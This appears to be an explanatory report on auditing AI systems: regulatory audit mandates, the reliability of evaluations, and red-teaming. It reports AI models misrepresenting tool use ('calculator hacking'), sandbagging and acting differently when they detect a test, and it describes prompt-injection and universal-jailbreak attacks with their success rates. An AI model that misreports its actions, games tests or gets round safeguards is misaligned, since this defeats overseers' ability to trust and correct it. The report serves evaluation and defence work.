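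Many of the obligations are also vague. A platform must decide on reports of illegal content in a "timely" manner, but the Act doesn't specify a deadline. If a platform decides that "timely" means within five days, its auditor can check 200 reports, find that staff dealt with 195 of them in time, and conclude that the platform complied. Another platform might set itself a limit of one day, meet it for only 150 of 200 reports, and get a worse audit opinion even though its service is faster.

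DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) found that the first reports included benchmarks the platforms had defined themselves. It rightly considers their disclosure useful, because readers can see how demanding each benchmark is. The Commission had issued rules for the audits in October 2023, but these are mainly an audit standard. They can guide auditors in gathering evidence without specifying how quickly a platform must act.

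The duty to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as threats to elections, is even harder to audit. Liberties, a civil rights group, compared the first two sets of risk reports that platforms wrote about themselves and found no meaningful change in how the platforms described and addressed threats to elections and public debate. A year of compulsory auditing had apparently not led the platforms to improve these self-assessments.

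### The second round

The second round of audits, in November 2025, covered 21 platforms and two search engines, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). Auditors gave the most negative opinions on content moderation duties.

After the first round of audits, X, the social network, replaced its auditor, FTI Consulting, with BDO, an accounting firm. FTI had been more critical of X than other auditors were of their clients, and had reached unfavourable findings on duties that the Commission was already investigating. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) describes the change as a way of avoiding FTI's recommendations. Companies also change auditors for ordinary reasons such as price, so the switch alone doesn't prove the motive. But the Act allows such a switch, and other auditors will have noticed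 that X replaced a critical one.

*Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* (Scott, 2025) describes how the Commission and national authorities used the first year's audits and risk assessments to identify the most common risks. It is less clear that the audits lead to penalties. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, but it had opened that investigation two years earlier, before any platform had published an audit.

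### Did the mandates fail, or their details?

All 19 designated platforms published an audit in the first round, compared with 18 of the 391 employers in the Cornell study. The comparison is imperfect because the platforms are a few huge companies that face fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover, while New York's law covers thousands of employers and carries much smaller penalties. But a platform on the Commission's list can't quietly decide that it is exempt. Most of the non-publication in New York therefore looks like a failure of scope and enforcement rather than evidence that compulsory audits cannot work.

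The scope would be fairly easy to fix. Wright and colleagues suggest covering any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however much weight the employer says it gives the result. The city could also make employers who claim an exemption file a short signed explanation. Officials could then check the explanation, and they could punish a false statement more easily than a missing web page.

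Vague requirements are a separate problem, and they vary by law. New York's law gives auditors a formula but doesn't set the score needed to pass. The DSA imposes many duties with few numerical standards for judging compliance. Illinois's SB 315 could repeat the DSA's problem, since its auditors will judge developers largely against frameworks that the developers wrote.

Compulsion itself causes some of the trouble. The audit of random scores probably exists because the law required a document, since it is hard to imagine an employer commissioning one for its own information. Compulsory publication also gives an employer with a bad result a reason to hide it. Sending the full results to a regulator in confidence would weaken that incentive, but job seekers would lose the information the law was meant to give them. Protecting employers from lawsuits if they publish and then fix the problem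 might work better, though it could leave people the tool had already rejected without compensation.

### Why frontier models are a different case

An auditor can count the thousands of decisions a hiring tool makes. Frontier laws are meant to prevent catastrophes that haven't happened, so an auditor has to judge how likely they are without a comparable record. Neither mandate required auditors to find out whether a model could help someone build a weapon or would hide its abilities during a test, so the record of these mandates can't show whether auditors would do this well under a legal duty.

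It should be easier to work out which frontier developers need an audit than which New York employers do, because there are only a few frontier developers and the American laws define them by computing power and revenue. But developers hold their own computing records, so a company that trains a large model in secret could still look exempt.

There is also no good evidence that either mandate reduced the harm it targeted. Nobody knows whether hiring in New York has become fairer, because the published audits cover too few employers and are too hard to compare from year to year. The first evidence from a compulsory yearly audit of frontier models will probably come from Illinois, whose requirement takes effect in 2028.

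## How reliable are audit tests, and do they predict behaviour in use?

Auditors in Illinois will have to rely partly on test results, many of them produced by the developers they are auditing. The value of those results depends on whether repeating a test gives about the same scores and whether the scores predict how the system will behave in use. A repeatable test can still predict poorly: Norvale's 200 questions gave low scores every time but revealed almost nothing about what the models could do.

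### Why scores move

A model's score depends partly on which tasks the tester chose and partly on chance, since language models usually pick their words with some randomness. Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*. They gave seven recent models 100 programming tasks written by working engineers, with five attempts at each task. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 67.3 percent and GPT-6 Astra 63.7 percent.

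Rerunning the same tasks would shift these averages by less than 2 points either way (95 percent interval). A different but equally reasonable set of 100 tasks could shift the models' scores by 3 to 6 points, so the gap between the top two models could easily be due to chance. If a law set a pass mark of 65 percent, Claude Opus 5.5 would pass and GPT-6 Astra would fail, but another set of tasks might reverse those results.

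Repeating a test makes its results more reliable, but small differences take many runs to detect. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites an analysis of coding agents in which detecting a 2-point improvement took about 9 full runs of a 500-task test, and detecting a 1-point improvement took about 36.

A steady average can also hide erratic behaviour. In *AgentLens* (2026), one mid-range model took the same test five times. Its overall score barely moved, but it passed some runs and failed others on 16 of the 32 items. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), an agent passed 24 tasks at least once in repeated runs but only 12 of them every time. An auditor who ran each task once would have counted some of the other 12 as successes and some as failures.

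### A 90 percent success rate

Suppose an agent handles each refund correctly 90 percent of the time. The chance that it gets eight in a row right is 0.9 to the eighth power, or about 43 percent. The same arithmetic applies to one job with eight steps that must all succeed. To finish such a job 90 percent of the time, the agent would need to get each step right about 98.7 percent of the time.

This calculation assumes that failures are independent. If a tenth of refunds are in a foreign currency, and the agent fails on all of those but no others, it will get eight ordinary refunds right every time. The company can then send the foreign ones to a human. An agent that fails at random also scores 90 percent, but the company cannot tell in advance which refunds to send to a human.

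Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, argue for measuring consistency separately from accuracy. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 airline customer service tasks. Each model attempted each task five times. They also reworded the instructions in five ways, changed the format of the data, and gave tools a 20 percent chance of failing.

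Their measure of consistency for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. Five successes out of five give 1, four give 0.36, and an even split would give 0. Five failures also give 1, because the results are perfectly consistent. The measure therefore means little without the accuracy figure.

Accuracy rose a lot over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains in customer service and almost none on the general tasks. Models that could solve a task often failed to do so every time, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. However, recent models' stated confidence matches their success rate more closely than earlier models' did.

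Two sets of tasks are limited evidence for a claim about a whole industry, and the newest models in the study are already out of date. Later models are still inconsistent, though. Claude Opus 5.5 fully solved 47 of the 100 programming tasks at least once in five attempts, but only 9 on all five. GPT-6 Astra solved 36 at least once and 15 every time. Vrdoljak and colleagues deliberately chose hard tasks, so these figures probably exaggerate how erratic the models are in everyday work.

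### Prompts, tools and graders

The models in the Princeton study by Rabanser and colleagues mostly coped well with broken tools, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. If an auditor tests only one wording, the result may therefore depend as much on that wording as on the model.

Test results can also depend on the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, instructions and memory. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) describes a test in which the same scaffold raised one model to the top score on one measure but made no difference to another model. An audit report should name the exact version, scaffold and settings that the auditor tested, because a finding about the bare model may not apply to the product a hospital buys.

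Many tests also use an AI model to grade the answers. *Vibe Code Bench* (2026) compared several graders on the same work. Human reviewers agreed with each other on 89 to 94 percent of the steps. One AI grader, GPT-5.2, agreed with the other AI graders on only 33 to 39 percent, so switching graders could turn a pass into a fail.

The tests themselves can contain errors. Vrdoljak and colleagues recount that OpenAI found material faults in 59.4 percent of the 138 problems it audited from SWE-bench Verified, for years the standard programming test. OpenAI also found signs that models had memorised answers. It stopped reporting scores on the test in February 2026 and recommended another, but withdrew that recommendation in July after estimating that about 30 percent of the replacement's tasks were broken.

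### Does the test measure what its name says?

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Norvale's test was supposed to measure knowledge of biological weapons but mostly measured willingness to answer. Repeating it a thousand times would have made the score more precise, but not a better measure of knowledge.

For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks published at leading conferences up to 2024. Most of the benchmark papers defined what they were measuring, but 47.8 percent of those definitions were contested. "Harmlessness", for example, is contested because people disagree about what counts as harm. Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of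 the rest could not tell whether a difference was real or due to chance.

The experts relied on their own judgment, and two experts reviewing the same paper agreed only moderately. The review also covers academic benchmarks, not the private tests that laboratories run before a release. But auditors often borrow academic benchmarks, and their faults are easy to miss. One of Bean and colleagues' examples is a mathematics exam that students take without a calculator. The exam uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score doesn't show that a model can handle awkward numbers.

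*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains two ways to check validity that psychologists have used since the 1950s. Scores on different tests of the same ability should rise and fall together (convergent validity), and they should be distinguishable from scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). If a "biosecurity knowledge" score tracked a model's refusal rate more closely than its score on other biology tests, an auditor would have good reason to doubt that the test measures biosecurity knowledge.

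### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose an auditor runs 300 trials of a medical chatbot and sees no dangerous advice. If the chatbot gave dangerous advice 1 percent of the time, the chance of 300 clean trials would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. The auditor can therefore be 95 percent confident only that the true rate is below about 1 percent. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean trials.

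If people use the chatbot a million times, a rate of 1 percent means 10,000 pieces of dangerous advice. The auditor would need about three million trials with no dangerous advice to be equally confident that the rate is below one in a million.

| Clean trials | Highest failure rate still plausible (95% confidence) | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
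| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The trials must also be independent and representative. If the auditor wrote 30 questions and asked each one ten times, and the chatbot always answers a given question the same way, there are only 30 independent trials. The plausible failure rate then rises to about 10 percent. If the auditor wrote all the questions in tidy English and patients write in a panic, the calculation doesn't apply to patients.

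Automation makes it feasible to test chat models on large numbers of conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested OpenAI models on about 100,000 conversations each, enough for a 95 percent chance of seeing a failure that occurs in 0.003 percent of conversations. Testing an agent that works for hours on each task would cost far more, and no number of ordinary conversations can establish the chance of a catastrophe that depends on rare circumstances.

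### Predicting one task at a time

An average score does not reliably predict how a model will do on a particular task. If a model gets 80 percent of a mathematics test right, the best estimate from that score alone is that it has an 80 percent chance of answering each question correctly, whether the question is easy or hard.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to better predict whether a given language model will answer a new question correctly. An AI model rated 16,108 questions on 18 scales, such as how much logical reasoning or scientific knowledge each one demands. The researchers then gave the questions to 15 language models and trained a simple program on the results to make these predictions from a question's ratings.

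The usual measure of such predictions is the AUROC, the chance that the program gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure. Guessing or using the average score alone gives 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. The program scored 0.84 on familiar kinds of task, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on entirely new benchmarks.

*Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) did something similar for coding agents. Its predictions scored 0.76 to 0.84 on new tasks from a familiar benchmark, and its best method scored 0.70 and 0.74 on two benchmarks held out of the training data. The approach estimates the abilities of the model and the scaffold separately, so it can predict how a new pairing will do. It can't make predictions for a model or scaffold that is missing from its data, as a model awaiting release usually is.

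These scores are good enough to help a company decide which tasks to send to a human, but too low to guarantee any single result. Forecasts also become less accurate in less familiar conditions, where they would be most useful. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) predicted how hard mathematics problems would be in a language it had left out, and its forecasts of the average score were off by about 3 points. Forecasts for individual models could be much further off, and one model scored 23 percent on English where the forecast implied 75 percent.

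### Forecasts checked against real use

The best direct evidence on whether tests predict behaviour in use comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed the model's last reply and had the new model write a replacement. An AI grader counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the new replies. After the release, the researchers made the same count in real traffic. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

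In 13 comparable cases where a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the simulation got the direction of change right in 12. OpenAI's usual test, a set of deliberately difficult prompts, got 7 right, about as many as guessing would. An auditor who used only the difficult prompts would have learned little about whether the new model would behave better or worse in ordinary use.

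The simulation did less well at predicting actual rates. For GPT-5.4, it did not beat the naive forecast that every rate would stay the same, partly because many rates hardly changed. Its largest error was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web search tool to do sums but behaves as if it had searched for something. The simulation forecast 17 cases per million replies, and the real figure was 352. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real software, which engineers may be able to fix.

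OpenAI staff tested OpenAI models and left out business customers and conversations with attached files. But they finalized the GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the outcomes and reported where those forecasts were wrong. Few other safety tests have been checked this way.

Outsiders don't have access to the private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Most forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate, which is accurate enough to tell common failures from rare ones but not to enforce a limit on the rate. The errors were about 37 times larger for failures involving agents, such as lying about using tools. Developers could narrow this gap by giving auditors recent conversations under confidentiality rules.

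### Models that recognise a test

A forecast can also fail because the model behaves differently when it detects a test. It might behave well because it expects somebody to check, or badly because it expects no real consequences. It might also deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging.

Models are good at telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) had 12 models classify transcripts of both kinds. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three big American developers did better than its predecessors. When Williams and colleagues at OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled at least 98.9 percent of the transcripts from each group of standard tests as tests, but only 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of simulated ones. Obvious clues, such as exam-style questions,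 seem to explain most of the difference.

A model can recognise a test without the result changing. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one experiment in which models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behaviour, and another in which researchers trained a model to act differently when it recognised a test. OpenAI reports that this awareness has already influenced some results in tests of whether models follow their developers' intentions. At least one outside evaluator has declined to give a verdict on a model because the model seemed to recognise the test. Declining was honest, but it would have been difficult under a law that required a verdict.

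Auditors can partly address this problem by building tests from real conversations, as OpenAI did. If they have access to a model's internals, they can also look for signs that it recognises a test, even when its answers don't show this. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones by the internal activity of all six models it studied. Realistic tests are hardest to build for the most dangerous behaviour, because an auditor cannot let a model act on a real power grid.

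### Abilities that testers miss

A tester who asks once, in one way, may conclude that a model can't do something it can do. Suppose a model gives a correct answer to a dangerous question in 10 percent of attempts. Someone who tries 20 times has an 88 percent chance of getting at least one correct answer.

The relevant measure for a refund agent is how often it succeeds on every attempt, whereas for a dangerous ability it is whether the model ever succeeds. These measures can differ widely. Claude Opus 5.5's score on the programming tasks rises from 67.3 to 80.9 percent if only its best attempt at each task counts. Norvale's rule required fewer than 20 correct answers but didn't specify how many attempts the model gets, so staff could comply by asking each question once.

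Repeated attempts still don't establish an upper limit on what a model can do. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that the results describe the model as it is now and put no bound on what it could do after further training. Better tools or prompts may also reveal more of what it can do, and a determined attacker will look for them. An auditor can honestly report that a team with certain skills failed to get dangerous help from the model in three weeks, but not that nobody could get it.

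### Changes after the audit

An audit describes a system on a particular date. In the OpenAI study, the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more while one model was in use than it did from one model to the next. Changes in how people used ChatGPT may explain some of this, as may OpenAI's adjustments to the model's standing instructions. In either case, a yearly audit can be out of date within weeks.

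Auditors could rerun a fixed set of tests after each update, as Tarnbrook could with its bank statements, but those tests would miss new kinds of failure. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and a test designed for earlier models would not have covered it. An audit report should therefore state which changes would make it invalid, much as the FDA's change plans do for medical devices.

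### What an auditor can state today

| Statement | Can current methods support it? |
|---|---|
| The company ran the tests it promised | Yes, from logs and records |
| This version scored 67 percent on this test, give or take 5 points | Yes, with enough tasks and repeated runs |
| This failure occurs in fewer than 1 percent of uses like those we sampled | Yes, if the trials are independent and representative |
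| This failure will become more common with the new model | Often, for large changes in ordinary chat; much less so for agents |
| The model can't help someone build a weapon | No, only that particular testers failed to get such help |
| The model is safe | No |

A pass-or-fail rule works best for a narrow property with plenty of known answers, but even then a model that breaks the limit can pass by chance. Under the 5 percent limit on missed tumours, a model that truly misses 5.5 percent has roughly a one in four chance of passing a test on 1,000 scans that each contain a tumour. If the company may try three times with fresh scans, the chance of passing at least once rises to about 60 percent.

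The regulator could demand 95 percent confidence, which would allow no more than about 38 misses in 1,000. The bad model would almost never pass, but a good model that truly misses 4 percent would fail more often than not. Using more scans reduces both errors. The law or the audit standard must specify the number of scans, the number of attempts and who bears the remaining risk of error. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) sensibly recommends setting minimum results before testing and reporting each measure separately, so that a high score on one can't hide a low score on another.

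For catastrophic risks, a failed test is much stronger evidence than a passed one. A model that gives working instructions for a weapon is clearly able to, but one that doesn't may still be able to, because the auditor may have used poor prompts or the model may have recognised that it was being tested. Legislators could therefore let a failure trigger a deeper audit or a delay, without letting a pass remove any duties.

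Without a pass mark, a company can publish a poor result and carry on, as Brackwell could with its hiring tool. But a pass mark for "safety" would reward developers for doing well on tests that may not measure safety. Until the tests improve, a mandate for frontier models can more usefully specify how many attempts testers make, what uncertainty they report and which updates require a new test.

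## Can auditors find the weaknesses an attacker would find?

A shop can tolerate an AI agent that mishandles one refund conversation in a thousand, as long as the failures happen by chance. But a thief who discovers which wording causes the failure will use it every time, and the average failure rate will no longer predict the shop's losses. Vulnerability testers look for such wordings, and they learn more from one success than from a thousand failed attempts because an attacker only needs to repeat the success.

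*The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that Anthropic hired an outside firm to test how well one setting of Claude Code, its programming agent, resists prompt injection. In this kind of attack, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, then tried a targeted attack, which succeeded roughly 60 to 80 percent of the time on a small sample.

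Both results can be right, because the 720 clean runs tested only attacks like the ones in those 72 scenarios, and Rehberger was free to look for a different kind. For the attacks tested, the runs show at best that the failure rate is below about 0.4 percent.

Persistence also helps attackers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes a 2025 competition in which people tried to make AI agents break their rules. Attacks succeeded on 20 to 60 percent of the forbidden behaviours with one attempt at each, depending on the model, and on nearly all of them with ten attempts for most models.

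### From threat model to retest

A vulnerability audit starts with a threat model, a statement of which attackers the testers will consider and what those attackers want. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) names three cyber scenarios: an intrusion into industrial control systems, a self-spreading attack on widely used software and a multi-billion-dollar intrusion into international banking. OpenAI reasons that such attacks take dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, so it worries most about universal jailbreaks, which get past a model's safeguards on many different requests. A test built on this threat model is less informative about an attacker who needs only one forbidden answer.

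OpenAI spent over 700,000 hours of chip time searching for flaws with automated red-teaming. With the best universal jailbreak from that search, an attacker could get the model to complete 10 percent of a set of cybersecurity tasks, compared with about 83 percent when nothing blocked the model. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, the same attack could not get the model to complete any of the tasks.

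People from four private organisations also attacked the system for more than a month, adapting their methods to its responses. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) made similar attacks over several rounds and found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round, often within hours. An auditor who had seen only the automated result might have thought the safeguards were nearly complete.

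The auditor should also examine the company's own security, because someone who steals the model's weights can cheaply train away its refusals instead of finding a jailbreak, and can run it without the company's monitoring. OpenAI lists access controls, monitoring and an insider-risk programme among its protections, but its account gives no test results. An auditor could test these protections by trying to break in, as security firms do for banks.

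Finally, the company repairs the flaws and the testers try again. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks that UK AISI had reported, though the institute expects further testing to find similar ones. Mundane problems can also prevent a proper retest. The Decoder reports that UK AISI developed a universal jailbreak for the earlier GPT-5.5 in six hours, and that OpenAI then updated the safeguards. The institute could not verify the final version because of a configuration problem.

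For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reran jailbreaks from earlier testing to check that the model resisted them, and also made new automated attacks.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

The largest exercises are public competitions. The 2025 competition drew almost 2,000 people, who made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and succeeded over 62,000 times. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on another, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. They succeeded 8,648 times, at least once against every model. Success rates ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

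Even a 0.5 percent success rate is a concern if attackers can easily keep trying. But the participants could see the agent's earlier conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, and real attackers often lack this information. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

Successful attacks also rose roughly in line with attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of attacks. But the organisers removed only exact duplicates, so many of the later successes may be small variations on earlier ones rather than new flaws.

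Government testers have measured how long an attack takes. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first and more than 7 hours in the second. That is a big improvement, but it comes from one pair of models in one of the best-defended areas. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from the same month, a UK AISI researcher describes a model that took about 5 hours to break on biological misuse and about 10 minutes on other harmful requests.

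The institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested by then. It also found almost no relationship between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack, so an auditor can't assume that a more capable model is harder to break. The institute attributes improvements in resistance mainly to the effort developers put into defences.

In July 2026 the non-profit FAR.AI ran the same attacks against four leading models. Timm, Struppek and colleagues built the attacks by combining 67 known techniques, either at random or with expert guidance (*AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). They counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than 75 percent of the harmful requests in at least one area, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

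| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert-guided combinations | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

GPT-5.6 Sol got a perfect score in FAR.AI's tests, although UK AISI had broken the same model in every round of its own. This is partly because FAR.AI tested the model after OpenAI had fixed the flaws reported before launch. The methods also differed. Timm and colleagues deliberately left out attacks that change in response to the target, while UK AISI's testers could adapt their attacks and had feedback from inside the safeguards.

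### What deeper access and more time change

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) explains how inside access helps testers find weaknesses. Anthropic gave the two government bodies versions of its models without safeguards, so that testers could develop an attack on the unprotected model and then refine it against each layer of protection. It also shared design documents, so the testers didn't have to search blindly for weak points.

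Testers could see the scores from the system's classifiers, smaller AI systems that flag dangerous requests and answers. With the scores, a tester can tell whether the last change to an attack brought it closer to succeeding, while an outsider learns only that the system blocked it.

Anthropic found that long collaborations uncover more complex flaws than single evaluations. It restructured its safeguards after one universal jailbreak, because blocking only that attack would have left the underlying weakness in place. This is the company's own account, and it did not compare similar teams with and without the access such collaborations provide. But the claim is plausible, and a one-week outside audit would probably have missed some of these flaws.

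Inside access also makes the results harder to interpret. A weakness that a government expert who can read the safeguards' scores finds in six hours may take an outsider weeks to find, and UK AISI expects novices to take far longer than its experts. But attackers have no deadline, and thousands of them can work at once. Audit reports should therefore state the testers' access and skills along with the hours they spent.

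### Estimating what both teams missed

Two teams that search separately can use the overlap in their findings to estimate how many flaws they both missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate fish populations, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

Suppose Norvale hires two teams to attack the same version of its model. The first finds 20 flaws, the second finds 15, and 6 are on both lists. The second team therefore found 6 of the first team's 20, or 30 percent. If it also found 30 percent of all the flaws, then its 15 are 30 percent of the total, which must be 50:

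20 × 15 ÷ 6 = 50

Together the teams found 20 + 15 − 6 = 29 different flaws, so an estimated 21 remain unfound. The estimated total of 50 is sensitive to small changes in the overlap. With 4 shared flaws it would be 75, and with 9 it would be 33.

The calculation assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find, which is rarely true. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analysed a September 2025 contest in which about 98 percent of active players solved the easiest task and about 34 percent solved the hardest. Both teams will tend to find the easy flaws, which increases the overlap and makes the search look more complete than it is.

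The error can be large. Suppose Norvale's model really has 250 flaws, 10 of them easy and 240 hard:

| | Easy flaws | Hard flaws | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual number | 10 | 240 | 250 |
| First team finds | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Second team finds | 7 | 8 | 15 |
| Expected overlap | 5.6 | 0.4 | 6 |

The teams report the same 20, 15 and 6 as before, so the estimate is still 50. In fact, 221 flaws remain unfound.

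The calculation also assumes that one team's successes don't make the other's more likely. Teams that read the same papers and use the same tools will find many of the same flaws and miss many of the same ones. If both teams test only in English, neither will find flaws that appear only in Swahili, and the estimate will be the same however many there are. Timm and colleagues found that their experts and their random search succeeded most often against the same models in the same areas, with a rank correlation of 0.93. Both used the same 67 techniques, so two separate firms might overlap less.

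The estimate can be too high if the teams divide the work. If one tests biology and the other cyberattacks, they will find few of the same flaws, however thorough they are. The teams also have to agree on what counts as one flaw, since FAR.AI's techniques alone can produce more than 100 million different prompts. If Norvale's teams tested the same areas and grouped their findings in the same way, 50 is best treated as a rough minimum.

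### Partial repairs

When a security researcher finds a flaw in ordinary software, a programmer can usually correct the faulty code and check that the attack no longer works. A language model has no single faulty line to correct, so its developer trains the model or a classifier to recognise the attack, but a reworded version may still get through.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and Amazon researchers found a way to make it identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls on the model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also blocks more harmless requests from programmers. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic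 restored access on 1 July.

Anthropic considered the flaw minor because several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. It also thinks that making any model completely resistant to jailbreaks is probably impossible. The episode showed that companies and governments had no shared scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since drafted a five-level scale for cyber jailbreaks. The score depends on how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to use and how easily attackers could obtain it.

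The developer of a hosted model can update its safeguards for everyone at once, while many users of ordinary software never install a patch. If a model's weights have been published, the developer can't repair the copies that other people already hold.

### Reporting flaws

Since 1988, software researchers have been able to report flaws to CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which arranges repairs with all the affected companies and helps researchers publish after a fixed delay. Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind told a 2024 workshop, described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), that AI had no comparable rules for reporting flaws. For instance, it wasn't clear whether researchers should warn only a model's developer or also the companies that build on the model.

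The channels for reporting jailbreaks to developers are still poor, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI evidence of a universal jailbreak that produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. OpenAI and Anthropic reward reports of jailbreaks that could help with such weapons, but researchers must sign confidentiality agreements that cover flaws even after they are fixed. A researcher may therefore be unable to warn a second developer whose model has the same weakness. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 does not require such an agreement.

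Google argues that a disclosure programme is the wrong tool for jailbreaks because addressing them takes long-term work across many fields. That may be a reason not to promise a quick repair, but it doesn't explain why a researcher with evidence of a chemical weapons jailbreak should have to report it through a feedback button.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse that would grade reports of flaws, warn every affected developer and publish how long each takes to fix them. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and might gain work from such a system, but the companies set the confidentiality terms that he and Barton-Cooper criticise. FLARE-AI, a tool that university researchers released in July 2026, already sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC, but developers do not have to respond.

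Publishing the full details of a flaw after it has been fixed is riskier for AI than for software, because attackers may be able to adapt the published method to the repaired model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential and let researchers describe the flaw in general terms.

### What an auditor can certify

An auditor can certify how hard testers tried to break a model, what they covered and how quickly the company repaired the flaws they found, but no amount of testing lets the auditor certify that the model has no universal jailbreaks. For example, Norvale's auditor might write that six specialists spent 40 days attacking the released version, with access to its classifier scores. They tested requests about biological weapons and cyberattacks, in English and Mandarin, but did not test whether an outsider could steal the weights. They found 29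 flaws. Norvale repaired 26 of them, half within four days, and the specialists could not get past those repairs after another week of trying.

A customer could compare that statement with another developer's if both auditors counted flaws in the same way. Speed of repair is the easiest part to manipulate, because a company can block the exact prompts in a report within an hour without fixing the weakness. The people who found a flaw should therefore try new variations before the auditor counts it as repaired.

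An auditor can also certify that a model withstood a set of known attacks. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard works this way. A model that fails it is open to attacks that other developers already block, so a regulator or government buyer could reasonably require a pass. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) warns that a clean result is "not a certificate of safety". Developers could train their models against a published list of attacks, so FAR.AI has kept some attacks unpublished and plans to revise the standard as attacks change.

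## Can an auditor be independent of the company that pays it?

If Norvale dislikes a report that lists 29 flaws, it can hire a different firm next year. Even an honest firm might then go easier on Norvale, because it knows why the last one lost the job. Illinois's ban on fees that depend on the result wouldn't prevent this. An experiment in India measured how much it distorts audits when companies choose and pay their own auditors, and what changes when someone else does.

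### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, heavily polluting factories in the state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly audit of their emissions from an auditor they choose and pay. Audit teams needed recertification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the state regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

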